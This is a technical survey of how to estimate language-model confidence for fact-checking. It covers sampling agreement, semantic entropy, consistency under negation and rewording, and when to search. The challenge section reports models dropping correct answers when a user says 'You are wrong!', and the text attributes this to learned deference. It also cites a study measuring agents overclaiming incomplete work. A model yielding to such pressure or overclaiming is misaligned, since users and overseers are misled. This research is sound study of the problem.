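If seven of ten replies label the Sydney claim false and three label it true, the verdict is "false" and the agreement is 0.7. With two labels, agreement cannot fall below 0.5, so 0.6 is near the minimum.

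Small choices in how answers are counted affect the score. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) fixes one main answer, takes K more samples, and scores the fraction of all K + 1 answers that match, counting the main answer itself. If the main answer is "true" and only three of ten further samples agree, the score is 4/11, or 0.36. Replies with no readable verdict can be left out or counted as dissent, and *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) calculates agreement both ways. With six "false" verdicts, one "true" and three unreadable replies, agreement is 0.86 if the unreadable replies are left out and 0.60 if they count as dissent. Counting them as dissent is safer if the model tends to run out of space on difficult claims.

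The procedure began as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question from each model and took the most common final answer. Compared with using a single chain, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems and from 75.3% to 81.6% on yes/no questions that require several facts. One of these questions was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The single chain answered yes, while two sampled chains answered no because Albany, New York, is larger, although they gave slightly wrong population figures.

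The idea behind voting is that correct reasoning chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. This is less convincing for true/false verdicts, because every mistaken chain ends in the same wrong label. Voting can also lower accuracy, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports for small models on hard science problems.

Wang, Wei and colleagues noticed, as a by-product of their work, that accuracy on the mathematics problems was higher where more chains agreed, and suggested that low agreement could indicate low confidence. Some researchers now use "self-consistency" to mean more than agreement among answers to a single question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to any required relation between a model's answers to different inputs, such as giving the same answer whatever opinion the user has expressed.

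### Sampling error

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model would return a verdict over thousands of runs. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval for that underlying share:

(s + z²/2K ± z√(s(1 − s)/K + z²/4K²)) ÷ (1 + z²/K)

Here s is the observed share and z is 1.96. For nine "false" verdicts in ten samples, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. With ten out of ten, the underlying share could still be as low as 0.72, and with ninety out of a hundred, the interval still runs from 0.83 to 0.94.

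Sampling error matters when the system compares agreement with a threshold. If the model would call a claim false 70% of the time, ten samples have about a 15% chance of producing at least nine "false" verdicts, enough to meet a threshold of 0.9.

Smaller samples are better suited to describing a whole test set than to judging one claim. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) ran each scientific claim through a model three times and reported how often all three verdicts matched. With three samples and three possible labels, a single claim's agreement score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. All the claims in that study were false or misleading, so a model that labeled one of them correct all three times would have perfect agreement and be wrong. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives a verdict, but they don't show whether the verdict is right.

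### What sampling adds to token probability

Suppose the model answers "True" or "False" without reasoning first, and gives "False" a probability of 0.82. At a temperature of 1, each sample has an 82% chance of being "False", so the share of "False" verdicts is only an estimate of 0.82. With ten samples, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 10), or 0.12. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,500 samples, but a single run gives the exact probability if the service returns probabilities.

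At temperatures other than 1, the share of samples that give a label estimates a rescaled probability. A temperature of 0.5 turns 0.82 into 0.95, so ten samples all agree about 60% of the time. Nucleus sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a limit such as 0.95. A label with a probability of 0.96 is then the only one kept, so agreement is 1 however many samples the program takes.

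Repeated sampling adds information when something besides the random choice of the final verdict varies between runs. If the model reasons before each verdict, agreement estimates how often its different lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion. In the earlier example, it would estimate the average of 0.70, even though each run on its own looked 99% certain. Varying the instruction can average out a wording's bias towards one label. Fetching different documents for each run shows whether the verdict depends on which ones the model read.

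Some of these sources of variation help more than others. With LaMDA-137B, another Google model, Wang and colleagues got 17.1% of the school mathematics problems right using a single chain. Voting over three sets of prompts raised this to 18.6%, voting over 40 orderings of the examples in the prompt raised it to 19.2%, and voting over 40 chains sampled from an unchanged prompt raised it to 27.7%. This suggests that varying the reasoning improves the vote more than changing the prompt does, although the comparison measured accuracy, not how well agreement identifies errors.

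Even so, agreement can take a lot of compute to measure in models trained to reason at length. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared agreement with verbal confidence in three open models on 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average AUROC for each signal.

| Subjects | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Verbal confidence, 1 sample |
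|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 |
| Other sciences | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 |

Outside mathematics, agreement needed about five samples to match a single stated confidence. In law, however, agreement between just two samples reached 0.614, against 0.574 for a single stated confidence. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning may already consider and discard several answers, so further samples add less information. In a test of one model with equal token budgets, agreement was indeed worse at ranking answers after long reasoning than after short reasoning.

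### Checking free text against other samples

To count votes, a program must be able to tell which answers match. This is difficult when the answers are paragraphs, because two samples can state the same facts in different words or mention different facts.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, addressed this by testing each sentence of a response against other responses to the same prompt. If the model knows a subject, its responses should repeat the same facts, whereas invented details should change from one to the next. One version of the method uses an NLI model. For each sample, it takes the scores for "contradiction" and "entailment", ignores "neutral", and applies softmax to the two:

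P(contradiction) = e^(contradiction score) ÷ (e^(entailment score) + e^(contradiction score))

The average over all samples is the sentence's inconsistency score. Another version prompts a language model with each sample in turn to check whether it supports the sentence. A reply of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 14 of 20 replies are "no" and the rest are "yes", the sentence scores 0.70. This version can penalise a true but minor detail, since a sample that omits the detail does not support it.

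Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They measured how well each score found inaccurate sentences using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the threshold changes. The language-model version scored 93.4 out of 100 and the NLI version 92.5, while GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5. Random guessing would score 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained an error.

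A harder test excluded passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and measured only the detection of sentences with major errors. The language-model version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for chance. The score rose to 65.3 when the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaced the 20 samples, so evidence helped most where the model had mixed facts with inventions.

The best version also needs many model calls. Passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples takes about 160 calls, in addition to generating the samples. Four samples did nearly as well for ranking whole passages, with a correlation with human scores of 0.765, compared with 0.783 for 20 samples.

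### Semantic entropy

Another approach groups whole answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to a question and used an NLI model to compare them in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The method adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

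semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) ln p(group)

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the meaning.

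Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using the open model OPT-30B. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the groups did almost as well, at 0.79, because the samples had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many mistakes.

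Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the tests to 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). For services that don't provide probabilities, they introduced a discrete version that replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. It performed about as well.

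With true/false verdicts, there is nothing left to group by meaning. If s is the share of the majority verdict, discrete semantic entropy becomes the entropy of the vote:

−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

With two labels, the entropy is 0.61 when s is 0.7, 0.33 when s is 0.9, and 0 when the vote is unanimous. It always falls as agreement rises, so the two scores rank claims identically and have the same AUROC. With three labels, the rankings can differ. Votes of 6–4–0 and 6–2–2 both have an agreement of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

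Semantic entropy can still help a fact-checker that turns claims into open questions. Farquhar and colleagues did this with 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. A checker could similarly ask "What is the capital of Australia?" instead of presenting the Sydney claim. Agreement on an open answer is also less likely to occur by chance than agreement on a true-or-false verdict.

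The grouping step can then introduce errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. More fundamentally, the method targets arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is unsuited to mistakes a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

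### Later tests

Newer tests give mixed results, and most still use question answering. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA with four small models. The AUROC was 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B but 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. With Qwen3 4B, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of almost zero, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. On biomedical questions, entropy scores alone could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% at any useful coverage.

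*BEACON* (2026) reports much weaker results on its own benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT. Its own method, which combines 31 features of a model's answers, reached 0.825 in its best run. The paper promotes this competing method and did not run SelfCheckGPT in its original form, but the low figures do show that a strong result on GPT-3 biographies or trivia may not carry over to other questions.

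In a test closer to fact-checking, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split responses into short claims and scored each one by how often it recurred in other samples. They combined this score with a second one from a verification step, choosing the weights on separate data. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the best combination gave all the weight to recurrence. After rescaling, the recurrence scores were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.006, but not very good at separating right from wrong. Their AUROC was 0.623, against 0.765 for the average probability of the answer's tokens.

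A claim's position in a long text can also affect the signal. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that immediately followed another than on the first in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model building on its first unsupported claim, which makes the next ones seem predictable. The figures compare unsupported claims only with each other, so they don't show how many an entropy threshold would catch, but they do give a reason to sample each claim in a fresh prompt, without the preceding text.

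The main difficulty with verdicts may be that repeated samples hardly vary. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether other models had honestly reported incomplete work. The judge chose among three labels in 774 cases and gave the same verdict in all eight samples for 705 of them. The study measured repeatability, not accuracy, and its cases were not factual claims. But if a fact-checker behaved the same way, 91% of its verdicts would have the highest possible agreement score, and agreement could not identify the errors among them.

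### Stopping early

The compute needed for repeated sampling depends mostly on how much the model writes before its verdict. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Qwen3-14B produced an average of 5,284 tokens per attempt at a mathematics problem. At that length, a confidence score based on ten samples requires more than 50,000 tokens.

A program can make fewer calls by stopping once enough samples agree, an approach that *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) traces to a 2023 method called adaptive-consistency. In the simplest version, a program with a budget of ten samples stops when one of the two labels has six votes. The other label can then get at most four, so the verdict is always the same as it would have been with all ten. With the overclaiming judge, stopping at five votes out of eight would have saved three calls in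 each of the 705 unanimous cases, or about a third of all calls.

Stopping sooner takes fewer samples but makes the agreement score less reliable. If a model returns "false" 70% of the time, its first three verdicts match in 37% of cases. A program that stops there and records an agreement of 1 treats a doubtful claim as certain. The 95% Wilson interval for three matching verdicts runs from 0.44 to 1, so the program has to store the number of samples with the score.

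If the system only needs to check whether agreement reaches a threshold, it can also stop sampling early on doubtful claims. Suppose it accepts a verdict only when at least nine of ten votes agree. Once "true" and "false" have two votes each, neither can reach nine, so the system can abstain or start a search after as few as four samples.

### Predicting agreement from a single run

Another way to reduce computation is to sample many answers during training and only one in use. Phillips and colleagues tested a semantic entropy probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states on the prompt and predicts whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Once trained, the probe removes the need to sample several answers and compare their meanings. Training it requires sampled answers but not knowledge of which are correct, which is useful where labelled claims are scarce. The probe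 requires access to the hidden states, and even a perfect probe would share the weaknesses of semantic entropy.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, an April 2026 study of Gemma 3 4B, trained the model to state a confidence based on repeated sampling. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, the number of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

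The planned version of the experiment failed because it kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all the training examples therefore called for high confidence, and the model learned to state it everywhere. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After seeing this, the researcher removed the filter and trained again, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. By comparison, the entropy of the answer's first token scored 0.701, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.837. The retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result needs to be repeated, since the successful version was an unplanned change to one model.

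The study also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" with ten samples, but it attributes this figure to the number of correct answers among the ten, which no one can count without already knowing the truth. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for Australia's capital, its agreement is 1 but its count of correct answers is 0. The count separates right from wrong so well because the model got 85% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time. A fact-checker assessing a new claim can measure only agreement, so it could not expect an AUROC of 0.999. The training targets depended on the same answer key, so the model learned to predict its own correctness rather than its agreement.

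## Consistency when the claim is negated, reworded or challenged

Agreement is measured by comparing a model's answers to the same question. A program can also change the question and check whether the verdict changes as logic requires. If a model labels both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" true, at least one verdict must be wrong, and we can tell without looking anything up. Rewording a claim shouldn't change the verdict, and neither should a user's opinion. Wang and colleagues test explanations instead of verdicts by having the model write them under opposite assumptions.

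### The rules and what a violation proves

Write p(A) for the probability the model gives to claim A being true. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, which include these:

| Test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Conjunction | p(A and B) is no larger than p(A) or p(B) |
| Disjunction | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A′), where A′ states A in other words |

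Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The two should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. Whatever the right probability is, their errors add up to at least 0.3, so at least one of them is off by 0.15 or more, though the test doesn't show which.

Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% probability of being true and a 60% probability of being false. If it bet on those probabilities, it could pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and $0.60 for one worth $1 if the claim is false. It would spend $1.30 and always get back $1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure this kind of incoherence by the largest profit that someone betting against a model could guarantee. They tested forecasts about stock returns, not factual claims, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

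True/false verdicts can contradict one another even when the probabilities behind them are coherent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of two unrelated claims and labels both true. It should give 0.36 to the claim that both are true, and so label it false. The three verdicts can't all be right. Claims that combine several facts can easily produce this kind of contradiction, so the conjunction test is more informative when it uses probabilities instead of verdicts.

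### Testing negation

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested models on negations of facts and on facts combined with "and" and "or". Many of the facts came from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 0.03 out of 1 for consistency when the prompt included no supporting context.

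Their negations of knowledge-graph facts replaced the object with a false one instead of adding "not". For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would become "The capital of Australia is Sydney". This works in an experiment, where exactly one of the two is known to be true. The test is less informative for a new claim, because both versions may be false. A model that accepts both Sydney and Melbourne as the capital contradicts itself, but it would be right to reject both.

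A model can also be highly consistent but very inaccurate. De Morgan's laws make some statements equivalent, such as "it is not true that A or B" and "A is false and B is false". In one of Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues' tests of these laws, consistency was 1.00 and accuracy 0.25, because the model called everything true. A negation test would detect that failure, but it can't detect a false belief that a model holds consistently. If a model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it can label the Sydney claim true, its negation false and the Canberra claim false, and pass every consistency test.

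In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested negation with the word "not" itself. They took 100 pairs of statements and 60 biomedical questions with supporting text, each with three possible labels similar to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For every label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, giving 480 pairs of questions. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they read the probability of the first token and also asked the model to state a probability.

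| System | Average gap between the sum and 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs when judged by its token probabilities, but more often accepted both when judged by its stated probabilities. The model and questions were the same, so part of the inconsistency comes from how one obtains the probability. A certainty threshold would not remove Qwen's inconsistency, because the average gap for its token probabilities was 0.296 where the model was least confident and still 0.272 where it was most confident. Jev's gap fell much more, from 0.142 to 0.018.

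The test may partly measure sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues also asked whether "either" of the other two labels applied, which means the same as asking whether the first did not. Jev's answers to these two questions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation gap.

Negated pairs can help correct a prompt's leaning towards "True" without any labelled claims. In the earlier example, the wording adds 1 to the logit of "True", so a claim that should favour "False" by 1.5 favours it by only 0.5, and its negation favours "True" by 2.5 instead of 1.5. Subtracting the negation's gap (the logit of "True" minus that of "False") from the claim's and halving the result gives the original preference, (−0.5 − 2.5)/2 = −1.5. The correction is exact only if the leaning is the same for both questions. For Qwen's token probabilities, the average shortfall was 0.095 on plain statements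 and 0.169 on negated ones, so the correction would probably be partial.

### When the model misreads "not"

A model can fail a negation test even though its original verdict was right. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the plain question correctly, they repeated that answer (here, "Madrid") between 37% and 71% of the time. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

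The six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer to the negated question when they were more confident in that answer. A fact-checker that rejected every verdict that conflicted with the answer to the negated question could therefore discard some of its best verdicts. The questions were open-ended, and models may handle "not" more easily in a true/false claim, but the result is a good reason to check a verdict further when it fails the test, rather than reject it outright.

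The conflict may arise late in the model's computation. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) trained a readout of the model's hidden states to predict its yes/no verdicts. The readout was nearly the same for the plain and negated questions at intermediate layers and diverged only in later ones. When the two verdicts disagreed, the part that stayed stable, once isolated, predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This measures agreement with the model's own verdict, which may have been false.

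### Claims with several parts

Frontier models now pass the simplest consistency checks almost every time, so these checks can't flag many errors. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on whether their probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for a full set of alternatives, summed to one. The median deviation was at most 0.02 for every model.

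Potash's harder test uses the law of total probability. If Z is a fact that bears on claim A, then:

p(A) = p(Z) × p(A if Z is true) + p(not Z) × p(A if Z is false)

In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge their reliability from their track records. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. When asked directly for the overall probability of closing, the model should therefore answer 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model answered each question in a separate prompt, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Other items came from HoVer, a set of fact-checking claims that each combine several facts, with invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory.

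The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse, especially on HoVer claims where the prompt described reliability in words instead of numbers.

In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). The average error was two to five times as large when the two routes clearly disagreed as when they nearly matched. This is good evidence that inconsistency can help find unreliable answers, though the models were reasoning from supplied records rather than checking real claims. Inconsistency also flags few answers from the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two clear disagreements in 130 tests.

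When the two routes disagreed, the better one depended on the model. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's clear disagreements but only 28% of Haiku's. An engineer would need labelled examples from the same model to decide which to use.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's inconsistency mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much more of Gemini's inconsistency persisted regardless of the wording.

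### Rewording the claim

The flip rate is a simple measure of sensitivity to wording. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) defines it as the share of claims whose predicted label changes after rewriting. It can miss large changes in confidence. With a cutoff of 0.5, a move from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, measured such changes in eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They used about eight paraphrases per fact and scored each one with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The score barely changed for many facts, but for others its standard deviation across wordings reached about 0.5 on a normalised scale, and occasionally more.

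Yet each method's ability to rank true statements above false ones stayed fairly stable from one set of paraphrases to another. Both findings can hold because scores can rise for some claims and fall for others without changing the overall quality of the ranking. A method can therefore do well on a test set even if its score for a single claim depends on how that claim is worded. Averaging over several wordings should help, but each one needs another call to the model.

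Paraphrases also need checking, since rewording a claim can change its meaning. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had a model restate 191,817 claims in four styles, then used a second prompt to check whether each restatement still answered the same yes/no question. Of the restatements in the authoritative style, 97.2% passed, compared with only 80.8% of those that appealed to consensus. When a restatement fails this check, a fact-checker can be right to give it a different verdict from the original claim.

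*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* gives its annotators a useful test for doubtful cases: two versions of a claim differ if some possible evidence would support one but not the other. Its guidelines still accept "arguably outperforms" as a restatement of "consistently outperforms". A strict fact-checker might reject that, since one inconsistent result would refute only the claim with "consistently".

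### Challenging the answer

Another way to test a verdict is to question it and see whether the model changes its answer. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they tried two separate replies, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!", neither of which contained new information about the question. The table shows how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

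| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 7% of its right answers when asked if it was sure, and 71% when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 54% when asked and 23% when told it was wrong. This difference between the models is hard to explain by doubt about the mathematics alone. Saadat and Nemzer think the models have learned conversational habits, including deference to the user. Training can encourage deference because human raters sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to a correct one.

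We can estimate from the counts how well "kept its answer" would work as a confidence signal. With only two scores, kept or changed, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers that changed and the share of right answers that changed. After "Are you sure?", this gives 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.27 for GPT-5.2. The calculation leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which can't happen with true/false verdicts. The rates may differ for factual claims, but the same challenge could be mildly useful with one model and misleading with another.

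The study's summary scores can hide these differences. Its "certainty robustness" score averages accuracy before and after the challenge, so it mixes knowledge with stability. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 scored 50 and Llama-4-Scout 38, although Llama kept 67 of its 73 right answers and GPT-5.2 kept only 61 of 133. A separate score adds the model's stated confidence when its answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, but would have scored 13,800 by stating a confidence of 100 every time.

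Pressure can also come from other text in the prompt. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. All the original answers were right, so a system that treated a change under pressure as a sign of error would have rejected many good answers. Misleading pages from a web search can put the same kind of pressure on a fact-checker.

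Xu and colleagues found that answers held up better when the model also knew related facts. Their score combines performance on the original question with performance on its neighbours:

score = share of samples right on the original question × geometric mean of the shares right on the related questions

They compared answers that all had perfect agreement. When other agents supplied misleading answers or information, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. But the score counts correct answers to related questions, so it requires an answer key for them. For an obscure claim, building that key could take more work than checking the claim.

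## Combining certainty and consistency to decide when to search

A fact-checker that searches the web for every claim spends time and money on many claims the model could have judged from memory. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches only when the model is unsure. The model receives the claim and any evidence found so far, with instructions to return a verdict if it can decide confidently and otherwise to write one search query. The program runs the query, adds the results to the prompt and asks again, until the model gives a verdict or reaches the search limit and has to decide with what it has. The model's choice between answering and searching is a form of verbal confidence, although the model never states its confidence as a number.

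FIRE's best-known result is a 7.6-fold cut in model costs relative to the average of three earlier systems, FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and SAFE, which search however confident the model is. Checking 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost $0.14 with FIRE, $1.49 with FacTool, $1.28 with Factcheck-GPT and $0.43 with SAFE. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE cut model costs about threefold with GPT-4o-mini and less than twofold with the larger GPT-4o. Search fees fell further, from an average of $3.30 for FacTool and SAFE to $0.20 for FIRE.

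FIRE was about as accurate as the other systems, partly because many of the test claims needed no search. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy by calculating F1 for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of claims deserving the label that receive it). GPT-4o did about as well without searching on two of the three test sets. On FELM-WK, a set of claims from language models' answers that require general world knowledge, its F1 for false claims was 0.65 without searching and 0.63 with it. Searching clearly helped only on FacTool-QA, where it raised F1 for false claims from 0.57 to 0.68.

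FELM-WK also has faulty data. Xie and colleagues examined 66 of its items that had received the wrong verdict and traced 33 of the errors to the dataset. Of these 33 items, 12 were not claims, 11 were unclear or subjective, and 10 probably had the wrong label.

GPT-4o-mini searched less when it could reason in writing. When the prompt forbade written reasoning, its search costs rose from $0.20 to $0.59. Its F1 for false claims fell from 0.70 to 0.62 on BingCheck but rose from 0.53 to 0.57 on FELM-WK, so the confidence that came with reasoning did not always mean better verdicts. On another dataset, requiring at least one search per claim nearly doubled search costs without raising F1.

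### Measuring the two scores

FIRE relies on the model to recognise when it is unsure. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC), which makes the decision from two measured scores instead. Certainty comes from the probabilities of the verdict tokens:

certainty = 1, if the two most likely tokens stand for the same label

certainty = |P(True) − P(False)|, otherwise

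Here P(True) and P(False) are the total probabilities of all the tokens for each label. If the totals are 0.05 and 0.95 and the top two tokens have different labels, certainty is 0.90. The totals are not rescaled to add up to one, so 0.08 on "True" and 0.02 on "False" give a certainty of 0.06. The prompt asks for the label alone, so no written reasoning comes first to push the probability towards 1.

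Explanation consistency tests whether the model states the same facts under opposite assumptions. The program prompts the model for K explanations that assume the claim is true and K more that assume it is false. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has reliably learned the capital should mention Canberra in both sets, even though this contradicts the assumption that the claim is true. A model that hasn't might produce a false history of Sydney as the capital in one set and name Canberra in the other.

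An NLI model compares every explanation in one set with every explanation in the other. It reads each pair in both orders, because its output can change when the two texts swap places:

consistency = 1 − (1/K²) × sum over all pairs of [c(t, f) + c(f, t)] ÷ 2

Here t is an explanation that assumes the claim is true, f is one that assumes it is false, and c is the NLI model's probability of a contradiction. With K = 2 there are four pairs. If their contradiction probabilities, averaged over the two orders, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7 and consistency is 0.3.

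Wang and colleagues don't give the value of K, which largely determines how much computation PCC needs. With K = 5, the language model writes ten explanations and the NLI model makes 50 comparisons. The NLI model is small, so writing the explanations takes most of the computation. PCC would need eleven language model calls to decide whether to search, compared with one for FIRE.

To get a single confidence score, Wang and colleagues combine the two "harmonically". They don't write out the formula, but the standard harmonic mean is:

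combined score = 2 × certainty × consistency ÷ (certainty + consistency)

The harmonic mean of a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.3 is 0.54/1.2, or 0.45, whereas their plain average is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so high certainty in a verdict can't make up for contradictory explanations.

### Four ways to handle a claim

The combined score serves only to measure calibration. The system decides what to do with a claim by comparing certainty with one threshold and consistency with another, which gives four cases. The table shows an example of each, with invented scores and both thresholds set to 0.7.

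| Claim | Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.97 | 0.95 | Answer directly |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | 0.90 | 0.30 | Search on the contradiction |
| The mayor of a certain small town resigned last week | 0.15 | 0.90 | Reflect, then search |
| The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in the same city as the author of "The Little Mermaid" | 0.20 | 0.35 | Deep search |

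For the Sydney claim, the model strongly favours "False" and mentions Canberra under both assumptions. The system accepts the verdict without searching.

Suppose the model assigns a high probability to "True" for the Great Wall claim, but one of its explanations is that astronauts saw the wall from the Moon and another is that the wall is far too narrow to see from there. Wang and colleagues regard this combination of high certainty and contradictory explanations as a sign of overconfident error. The system picks the most contradictory pair of explanations and has the model write a search query to settle the disagreement, such as "have astronauts seen the Great Wall from the Moon".

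The claim about the mayor concerns an event after the model's training. The model's explanations might be that mayors often resign for personal reasons and that most serve a full term. Both are true in general, but neither shows whether the claim is correct, so they don't contradict each other. The system tells the model that its confidence is low and asks it for a search query to find the missing information, which would probably contain the name of the town and the word "resignation".

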